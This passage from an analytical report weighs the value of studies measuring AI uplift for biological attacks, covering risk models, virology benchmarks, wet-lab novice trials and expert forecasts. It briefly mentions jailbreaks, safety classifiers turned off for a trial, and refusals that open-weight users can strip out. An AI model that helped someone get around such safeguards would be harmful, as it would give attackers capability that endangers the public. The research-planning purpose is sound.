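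The two effects also multiply each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only the share who make an attempt to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both pushes expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

The model gives a reason to take fairly short trials seriously. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month's effort, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. AI would therefore add most to the risk if it helped people succeed before they gave up, and a trial lasting a few months can test whether it does.

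The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians of the simulated results, but a value-of-information calculation needs means, which a few very bad cases pull upwards. If the results are roughly lognormal, as products of many uncertain factors often are, the means are about four times as high as the medians.

Uncertainty about the size of the harm hardly matters for cheap safeguards. Righetti puts the harm added by AI at between $10 billion and $1 trillion a year. Even at the bottom of that range, a safeguard that averted 1% of the harm would be worth $100 million a year. A government considering a $50 million safeguard of that kind would not need a better estimate of the harm if AI had clearly passed his tests. Finding out whether AI has passed them, or whether the safeguard would avert 1% of the harm, would be more useful.

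### Which attackers to study

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) asks whether the greater risk comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot of power. In its model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each. According to the abstract, a powerful actor would probably be responsible if an event happened, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

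As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 powerful actors each have a 90% chance of passing each step, and 100,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance. The powerful actors account for about 94% of the expected successes if there are eight steps, but only about 4% if there are four.

Righetti's estimates show a similar reversal. Science graduates outnumber people with a laboratory PhD in biology by more than 100 to one, yet on his central values the PhDs account for roughly three quarters of the risk without AI. In the scenario where AI passes the laboratory and practical tests, science graduates account for about 60% of the risk.

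The right participants for a study depend on how many of the barriers to a biological attack AI removes. If most barriers remain, experts and state programmes are more likely to be the source of an attack, and a trial with novices studies people who would probably fail even with AI. If AI removes several barriers at once, novices matter more. A trial that takes the same participants through several harmless stages in sequence is probably more informative than separate trials of each stage, because it can show whether AI removes several barriers for the same people.

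Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak actors together represent most of the danger, but they argue nearly the opposite in their abstract. He recommends intelligence work to detect the large research programmes that a serious weapon would need. That advice fits their actual result well, as long as the chain of steps an attacker must complete stays long. Their result concerns only who would be responsible if an event happened, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on prevention.

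### Why the widest range may not be the most valuable to narrow

Murray and colleagues say that risk models can guide the choice of evaluations by identifying "the largest sources of uncertainty". Those sources are a sensible place to start, but the most uncertain factor may not be the one that affects the decision.

Suppose a government has decided to pay for one of two safeguards, filters on AI models or DNA screening, and each costs $50 million a year. The expected loss without either safeguard is equally likely to be $20 million or $1,980 million a year, depending on how many people want to attack, so it averages $1,000 million. Filters would avert 30% of the loss. Screening is equally likely to avert 10% or 40%, so it would avert 25% on average.

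With no further information the government chooses filters, which avert $300 million on average, compared with $250 million for screening. The two unknowns then have very different values:

- Learning the number of attackers is worth nothing, because filters avert more than screening whether there are many attackers or few.
- Learning how well screening works is worth $50 million. There is a 0.5 probability that the government would switch to screening and avert $400 million instead of $300 million.

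Uncertainty about the number of attackers makes the loss uncertain by a factor of about 100, while the effectiveness of screening is uncertain by a factor of only 4. But the number of attackers changes the loss under both options by the same proportion, so it cannot change which option is better.

Learning the number of attackers becomes valuable if the government can also choose to do nothing. When the expected loss is only $20 million, neither safeguard is worth its price, and a government that knew this would be $44 million better off without filters. The EVPPI of the number of attackers is then $22 million, still less than half the value of learning how well screening works. An EVPPI therefore depends on which options are being compared, and adding an option can change how the unknowns rank.

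A wide range can also mislead when it reflects real variation. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million, even though he rates the evidence as high, because natural pandemics differ that much. More research could improve the estimate of the average, but it could not reveal how bad the next pandemic will be. An analyst who treated the whole range as something a study could resolve would overstate the study's value. Murray and colleagues avoid this by asking experts how unsure they are about each factor, rather than how much it varies from case to case.

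### An attempt to automate the ranking

At a weekend hackathon in April 2026, Marx tried to have language models do most of this work, including choosing the factors. One model generated causal chains from the *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, a 2024 report by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Each chain ran from a source of risk through one to five intermediate events to a harm. Software then looked for events that appeared in different chains under different names and merged them. Another language model supplied a low, middle and high value for each probability and a dollar range for each harm. A nested simulation used these values to estimate the EVPPI of the intermediate events.

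The five highest-ranked events concerned the response to outbreaks: unmitigated transmission in the first wave, an uncontrolled first wave, contradictory policies between agencies, vaccine delays, and an unmitigated outbreak abroad. Only one of the 27 ranked events described a use of AI, the spread of tailored anti-vaccine messages, and it ranked 25th.

This is weak evidence that research on AI is a poor investment. The source document covers biodefence in general, including farm diseases and hospital staffing, so most of the chains had nothing to do with AI. Safety filters also repeatedly blocked the language models from answering, especially about biological risk, so the factors most relevant to AI misuse are the most likely to be missing. Marx warns that the results may underrepresent the blocked topics.

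Marx also asked for each estimate only once, although the technique he adapted recommends repeating the question in different words. An AI coding tool wrote nearly all the code, and he reviewed it less thoroughly than he thought he should have. He is not an expert on biological risk and could not judge whether the chains were sound. In a test, the model that checked proposed merges accepted 16% of the false ones and rejected about a quarter of the good ones, and the top two events in the ranking look like the same event under two names.

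The most serious gap is that Marx never lists the interventions he compares, so a reader cannot tell which decision the ranking applies to. He is right to warn against basing decisions on it.

The emphasis on outbreak response could still be correct. A slow vaccine makes every outbreak worse, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, so learning how to speed up vaccines could affect a larger loss than learning about a single kind of attack. Testing this would require a model with named options and estimates that specialists had checked.

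### What no affordable study can measure

Righetti expects uncertainty about the share of people who would try to cause an epidemic to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about his other factors. Public records omit plots that police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. For one toxin, the records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some specialists told him the true number of people with such intent was above 10.

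Waiting for more data would not help much. Suppose one analyst expects a capable attacker once a century on average, and another expects one every thousand years. Thirty years without an attack would favour the second analyst by only about 1.3 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without an attack. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better with private information, as Righetti notes, but a charity cannot buy that information by funding a trial.

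Some other factors are almost as hard to measure. Nobody can safely test whether a particular pathogen would spread through a human population, and Righetti left out some of his reasoning on this factor because it was too sensitive to publish. Trials also cannot measure how many more people would consider an attack if AI made success more likely, because the recruits have no wish to attack anyone. A model can use expert probability estimates for these factors, but they do not replace measurements.

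Analysts can still calculate a break-even value for such a factor. In the example with two safeguards, filters are worth their $50 million cost if the expected loss exceeds about $167 million a year.

The number of attackers also affects the value of studies that do not measure it. If the expected loss in the example is $20 million, a perfect test of DNA screening is worth nothing, because screening would not pay for itself even if it averted 40% of the loss. If the expected loss is $1,980 million, the same test is worth $99 million. A funder who cannot measure the number of attackers therefore has to check over how much of that range the test would be worth its price.

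## Benchmarks and controlled trials

Laboratory skill is one of the few factors in Righetti's model that researchers can measure directly. The cheapest way is to ask an AI model written questions about laboratory work. Researchers can also have people solve a biology problem at a computer, giving only some of them access to AI, or test what people can make in a wet lab. The more realistic tests cost more and take longer, so a funder needs to know how much more uncertainty each would resolve.

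### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The best known in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

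To get a VCT question right, the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, according to Zhang and colleagues, who used the test in their own trial. Someone guessing at random would be right at most one time in 16, so the virologists' average of 22% is well above chance, though far below the latest models' 55% to 61%. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague or a language model. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them in their own specialities in early 2025, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

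LAB-Bench tests general skills in biology research, so it is broader and less closely tied to misuse than the VCT. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes LAB-Bench's questions as more artificial and less challenging than the VCT's. One part, ProtocolQA, tests whether models can find errors added to published laboratory protocols. Epoch AI points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Models have also done less well on this part. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, against 54% for experts.

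Benchmarks cost more to create than people tend to assume. Righetti, who helped run Active Site's wet-lab trial and wrote about it for METR, puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and estimates $0.4 million for the VCT. Their advantage is that a developer can run an existing benchmark on each new model in the days or weeks before release.

A low benchmark score is easy to interpret, because a model that knows less about laboratory work than the people it is supposed to help probably does not help them much. A high score could mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it is good at written questions. Nearly every new model now gets a high score, since models beat experts on most biology benchmarks. In the invented example of a government deciding on a $50 million safeguard, suppose a benchmark would raise an alarm 95% of the time if AI raises the risk a lot and 80% of the time if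 it does not. An alarm would move the government's estimate from 20% to about 23%, which is still below the 29% at which it would act. Neither result would change the government's decision, so the benchmark would have no value for it.

### Trials at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices do better on biology tasks when they can use AI. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could use several models and compare the answers. They were 4.16 times as accurate as participants with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

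The result is less certain than that interval suggests. Forty-seven of the participants had science or engineering backgrounds, and each typically did one long computing task. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written questions, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person's results under both conditions is a good way to cancel out differences in ability, but ten people, most of them staff paid by the hour, may not represent novices in general, however many questions they answer. Some participants also had experience testing language models, and a few found LAB-Bench questions posted online.

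The most important result for interpreting benchmarks, though a less publicised one, is that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. So the novices sometimes ignored good advice or failed to ask for it, and a benchmark score overstates what a novice will get out of a model. It may be a better guide to what a more skilled user would get. On three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI still beat experts who had only the internet.

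Anthropic runs its own trials, in which biologists write plans and specialists grade them. In the trial it reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone on a task about reconstructing a virus. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, the average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a ratio of about 1.7. The lower ratio does not show that the newer model helps less, because the tasks differed and a score of 0.37 can rise by a factor of at most 2.7 on a scale that ends at 1. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

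A written plan is a weak test for novices, who may be unable to carry it out. It is a better test for experts, because they already have the practical skill and what they lack may well be something a model can write down. Trials that use written plans are therefore more useful for decisions about experts, such as whether a model has reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, than for decisions about the general public. Their main weakness is that the developer is testing its own product.

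The timing of an uplift trial matters more for models with open weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter language model whose weights the company is making public, and includes biological weapons among its safety evaluations. The company reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across several types of harm. People can change this behavior once they have the weights, so an uplift trial for an open model needs a version that does not refuse. The trial also has to finish before the weights are public, which leaves little time for a large one.

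### Trials in a wet lab

#### The Los Alamos pilot

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. The participants had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

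On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Four of the people with AI had succeeded by the end of a second attempt. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but the attempts it describes add up to only two successes. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so these figures don't measure what people could do without that help.

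The pilot's more useful lessons were about how to run trials. An early version used a chatbot that could see and talk, which participants found distracting. It also kept telling them to press a red button that their machines did not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task should be safe, representative of a real threat, and hard enough that almost nobody in the internet-only group finishes it. They also recommend splitting the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that researchers can see which segments AI helps with.

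They also argue that because people vary so much, uplift studies should aim for detailed observation rather than statistical significance. They are right that a funder can do without significance, but it still needs some idea of how large the effect is, and a study of ten people cannot provide that.

#### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger attempt by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks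 in the summer of 2025.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own protocols and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask another person for help. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

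The trial had five tasks. Three core tasks together represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants made a harmless virus. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The figures for the separate tasks come from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
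|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). People with AI succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the others grew cells successfully, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so this result should be treated with some caution.

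For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. It gives an estimated uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's summary quotes only the second interval, which readers can easily mistake for the interval around 1.42. Hong and colleagues chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

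#### How much the result should change minds

Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered, meaning it had too few successes to detect the effects they were looking for. It still provides some evidence, and how much depends on the size of the effect in question.

Righetti's proposed warning sign is a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who succeed. The main result is about 38 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it added ten points, even when each hypothesis is paired with the internet-only success rate that makes the result most likely. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a ten-point effect below 3%, at least for mid-2025 models and these tasks.

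The result is only weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate. It is about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if AI doubled the rate, so someone who started at even odds between the two would still give the doubling a probability of 28%.

Only the smaller effect remains in doubt, but it could still matter. In Righetti's model, a ten-percentage-point rise in science graduates' laboratory success rate would roughly triple the annual risk of a lone-attacker epidemic. Doubling the rate from 1% to 2% would raise the risk only from about 0.16% to 0.19%. That increase would still mean nearly 800 extra expected deaths a year, enough to justify a cheap safeguard but perhaps not an expensive one.

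These calculations assume that the trial resembled a real attempt, but it was easier in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. Its harmless virus is also generally considered easier to make than influenza. The 6.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus. On the other hand, a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and learn to use the models better than the participants did, since four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

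The internet-only result was still useful. Writing for METR, Righetti says that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI, and that the trial provides a baseline for judging later trials. The result also surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had made forecasts.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. Registering the main measure in advance and publishing the analysis code also make it harder for anyone to bias the result.

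### Why the novices failed

The same trial provides evidence on whether novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge or because models mislead them. Growing human cells is a good test of the first explanation because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers expected novices to struggle, but 55% of the internet-only group succeeded, and AI seems to have helped more on this task than on any other core task.

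By contrast, the AI group did no better than the others at assembling DNA, although much of that task is desk work that a language model seems suited to, such as comparing sequences and deciding what to order. Hong and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

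If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with the hands-on task and most with the desk work, but the results did not follow this pattern. They fit SecureBio and RAND's later finding that bad advice was part of the problem, though newer models may give less of it.

Tacit knowledge still mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows what a technique should look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think AI was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence that extra use does not help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

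Transcripts are a cheap source of further evidence because Active Site has already paid to collect them. A funder could pay researchers to put the participants' original questions to newer models and count how often the bad advice disappears. This would cost a small fraction of the price of a new trial and could show whether one of the known causes of failure has gone away, though it would not show what people would do with better answers.

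### What a larger sample would buy

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The table shows how many people each group would need for 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold, if 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone.

| Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
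| 25% | 61 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 16.6% (ten points higher) | 160 |
| 15% | 213 |
| 10% | about 1,030 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people, although the exact number also depends on the success rates. Active Site's groups of about 76 were large enough to detect a rise to 25% but not a rise to 15%. With ten people in each group, twice as many as the Los Alamos pilot had, a rise from 6.6% to 25% would produce a significant result only about one time in eight.

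Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. For a gap that wide, 75 people per group would have given them 90% power. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than their pilots suggested. With the success rates they actually saw, they calculate 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (about 12% succeeding with AI) and 73% power to detect a tripling (about 17%). A funder considering a large trial should probably pay for a larger pilot first.

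The hard tasks did make large absolute effects easier to detect. Detecting a ten-percentage-point rise would take about 390 people per group from a baseline of 50%, compared with 160 from 6.6%. This supports the advice from Los Alamos to choose tasks that almost nobody can do without AI, provided the effect of interest is a large absolute one. Very hard tasks are a poor choice for detecting a modest proportional improvement, such as the estimated 1.4 times, because nearly everyone in both groups fails.

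The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 160 people per group would cost about $4 million, and one with 213 per group about $5.3 million. Actual costs should be lower, because METR describes most of the costs as fixed. Detecting a rise to 10% would take more than 2,000 people, which seems impractical in a wet lab.

Researchers can learn about small effects more cheaply by counting the steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did in a secondary analysis, instead of recording only success or failure. They can also give people more time, so that more of them finish. But an attacker who completes three quarters of the steps has not made anything, so a funder who relies on step counts needs a further argument to infer extra risk from extra progress.

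The right sample size depends on the smallest effect that would change somebody's decision. A developer that would strengthen its safeguards only after a ten-point rise would need fewer than 213 people per group. A developer that would act on any sign of uplift may not be able to afford a large enough trial, and would do better to adopt the safeguards and spend the money on something else.

Money may not be the main constraint. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, reports that a team of four worked on it for more than a year, and he thinks the field lacks skilled people, especially those who can run operations, more than it lacks funds. He has an obvious interest in seeing more such trials. Still, his account suggests that a funder would get more from supporting a permanent team than from paying for a single trial. Much of that year went on designing tasks, getting ethical approval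 and recruiting, and a team that has already done this should be quicker the next time.

### Novices or experts

Critics of novice trials argue that they test the wrong people, because experts can judge a model's answers and so will get useful help from it well before novices do. If governments and developers wait to act until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for a long time. The critics add that past attackers often had scientific training. The weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo included members with graduate degrees, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

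Some evidence suggests that experts gain more than novices. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students planned tasks related to a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often did worse than the models they were using, which is consistent with experts gaining more because more skilled users might get better results from the same models.

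The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause an epidemic, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but its 200,000 people with biology doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. That comparison assumes experts are no more likely than others to try. Righetti instead assumes that people with a laboratory doctorate in biology are about ten times as likely to try as science graduates.

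Even if novices would eventually account for most of the risk, a trial with experts could give an earlier warning, which is worth more because it leaves more time to act. An expert trial would also be more useful for large developers' decisions, because they already take precautions against novice uplift and are much less sure about uplift for experts. A novice trial is still more useful to someone deciding whether to publish the weights of a model whose developer has not taken such precautions.

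No wet-lab trial seems to have tested experts. The published ones have used novices, and all but Active Site's have been small. An important part of the risk estimates has therefore not been measured directly. Righetti, for example, relies only on judgement when he assumes that an AI model that passed his tests would raise the share of people with laboratory doctorates who could make a virus from 20% to 40%.

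Testing that assumption the way Active Site tested novices would take about 80 people with doctorates in each group, all willing to leave their jobs for weeks. Writing for METR, Righetti gives further reasons why expert trials are harder. Researchers can check whether someone has followed an established procedure, but success is harder to define when the task is to do something new. Work near the limit of what experts can do is also more likely to produce dangerous knowledge, so it needs more oversight. He recommends starting to pilot designs for expert trials now.

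Experts also differ much more from one another than novices do. A virologist with 20 years of experience and a researcher two years out of a doctorate could end up in different groups by chance, and the gap between them could hide the effect of the AI. A crossover trial reduces this problem by having each person do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half of them doing the AI task first.

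A crossover trial can need far fewer participants than an ordinary trial. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 experts would estimate the average effect about as precisely as an ordinary trial with 100. But someone who has spent a week with a good AI tutor will carry some of what they learned into the task without AI, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. The two tasks also have to be equally difficult but different enough that doing the first does not prepare people for the second, and finding such pairs would require a pilot study.

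A crossover trial would probably measure time saved or the quality of the result, because most experts would eventually finish a routine task with or without AI. If the trial found that AI cut the time for a difficult procedure by 40%, a company could learn a lot about the value of AI to its own scientists, but it would be harder to estimate how many more attacks would succeed. Tasks that only about a fifth of experts can complete in the time allowed would be more useful for that estimate.

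People with some university biology and a little laboratory experience may be the best group for the next wet-lab trial. They are easier to recruit than experts and may benefit more from a model than complete novices do. Many of them would also finish the tasks, so a trial of affordable size could measure a smaller proportional effect. Active Site has said it wants to extend its methods to other skill levels, including doctoral students. The argument about experts depends on whether training increases the benefit of AI, and the trial could test this by including a group of complete novices doing the same tasks.

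## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Researchers use forecasting surveys to collect judgements about quantities that no trial can measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. They ask specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, how likely an event is and how likely it would be under stated conditions. A funder can pay for a survey as a study in its own right, or use one to estimate what another study is worth by asking forecasters in advance which result they expect and how each result would change their view of the risk.

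### Expert estimates of the risk

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes what the Forecasting Research Institute calls the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

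Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI reached a stated level of ability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Some other scenarios produced similar increases, and the generalists gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

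When the institute surveyed a different mix of forecasters after August 2025, with o3's result already public, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, so 1.5% should not be taken as the experts' current estimate. The experts in the first survey probably imagined that a model able to beat the virologists so early would be far ahead in other ways too. They also seem to have thought the scenario unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% in the scenario can give the scenario a probability of at most 20%, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already the full 0.3%.

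The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. Under these safeguards, developers of leading models would keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, and DNA suppliers in major economies would screen both orders and customers.

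If the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year. But the forecast combines the effects of model safeguards and DNA screening, and a funder choosing which to test would need to know how much each contributes. The experts were also judging safeguards that work roughly as intended, so tests are still needed to find out whether they do.

The experts' fivefold increase is close to the roughly sixfold increase in Righetti's model of lone attackers. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because the institute helped run the survey that Righetti used to check his model.

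### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Nobody can check a 0.3% forecast within a useful time, but the institute could check forecasts of the results of Active Site's wet-lab trial with novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes 77 people's forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

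| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues resampled the data, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in just over three quarters of the samples.

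Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. The risk question covered any human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

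This is a small change, given that the result surprised most forecasters. Most of them thought success in the trial was closely related to being able to make influenza, and they lowered their forecasts of novices making the virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. They seem to have believed that most of the risk of an outbreak comes from other sources. The definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, for example, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about those.

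Even the small change may not be entirely due to the trial, because other news arrived during the three months and the forecasters saw one another's estimates. For the same reasons, the narrower range of opinion that Parry and colleagues found in the second survey cannot be attributed entirely to the trial.

The second survey also asked about a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The relationship is roughly linear, with each extra percentage point of success adding about 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk. A ten-point rise, Righetti's proposed warning sign, would add about 0.2 points. His own model gives a fairly similar increase, about 0.3 points, for the same rise among science graduates.

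The hypothetical answers may be too high. The same people's median estimate was 0.2% when nobody asked them to imagine a repeat, but 0.3% even in the most reassuring of the three cases. One person's overall estimate should lie between their estimates for the different cases. Group medians do not have to follow this rule, but the mismatch suggests that imagining a specific result may have raised the estimates.

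### From a changed forecast to a better decision

To find out what the trial was worth, a funder has to connect these forecasts to a decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. At a risk of 0.3% a year, the expected loss is $3 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth $1.5 billion a year. At 0.2%, it is worth $1.0 billion a year.

The trial's result therefore changes the government's decision only if the safeguard costs between $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion a year. At $1.2 billion, a government that followed the median forecaster would have adopted the safeguard before the trial and would drop it afterwards, leaving it $200 million a year better off after allowing for the extra risk. At $100 million or $5 billion, it would make the same choice with or without the trial.

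That calculation values one result after the fact. A funder deciding whether to pay for a trial needs its EVSI, which averages over all the results it might give, and the answers about a repeat supply some of what is needed:

| Success with AI in a repeat trial | Median estimate of annual risk | Annual value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | 0.7% | $3.5 billion |
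| 50% | 1.3% | $6.5 billion |

Suppose the safeguard costs $2.5 billion a year. A government that puts the risk at 0.3% would not adopt it, but would after a 25% result, gaining $1.0 billion a year on average. A 5% chance of that result would make the trial worth $50 million a year, and a 1% chance of a 50% result would add $40 million a year. A repeat at the original trial's cost of $1.9 million would pay for itself within a year even if the chance of a 25% result were only 0.2%.

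These calculations assume that the government would spend $2.5 billion a year because of one trial. If there were a one in 20 chance that it would, the $50 million would fall to $2.5 million, which would barely cover the cost.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The $1 trillion figure is probably the most serious simplification. It is the smallest damage that counted in the survey, or 100,000 deaths at roughly $10 million per death. Many forecasters also worry about far larger events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces forecasts from a 2022 tournament about a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. The median superforecaster gave this a 0.25% chance by the end of 2030, and the median expert gave it 1.22%.

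Even the superforecasters' figure implies about a 0.03% chance per year of an event that would kill at least 80 million people. That is an expected loss of about 24,000 deaths a year, or $240 billion, 80 times the $3 billion used above. A government that believed this should adopt almost any safeguard that halves the risk, whatever a trial finds. But people find it hard to judge probabilities this small, and estimates of the expected loss from the worst cases depend almost entirely on those judgments.

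The calculation also uses the median forecast as the decision-maker's estimate of the risk. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. The same safeguard is worth at most $25 million a year on the first group's forecasts and at least $5 billion on the second's, so the choice of which forecasters to believe matters far more than the change from 0.3% to 0.2%. Using the mean instead of the median would raise the first survey's estimate to at least 0.33%, because a few high forecasts pull the mean up.

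Finally, no real safeguard would halve the risk from every source. Filters on an AI model would do little about a leak from a laboratory that does not use AI. If accidents accounted for half of the 0.3% and the safeguard halved only the risk from deliberate attacks, it would be worth $750 million a year instead of $1.5 billion. Surveying forecasters about accidents and attacks separately would be more useful to a funder and should not cost much more.

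### The chance of a surprise

After learning the result, forecasters expected a low figure for the AI group if the trial were repeated, with a median forecast of 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%.

That narrow range probably shows how little the forecasters' best guesses differed, not how sure each of them was. Chance alone would produce a wider range of results. In an AI group of 77 people, as in the original trial, five successes is the only result that falls between 6% and 7.5%. If the true success rate were 7%, the result would fall outside that range more than 80% of the time. A result of 25% would still be very unlikely unless AI had become more helpful to novices.

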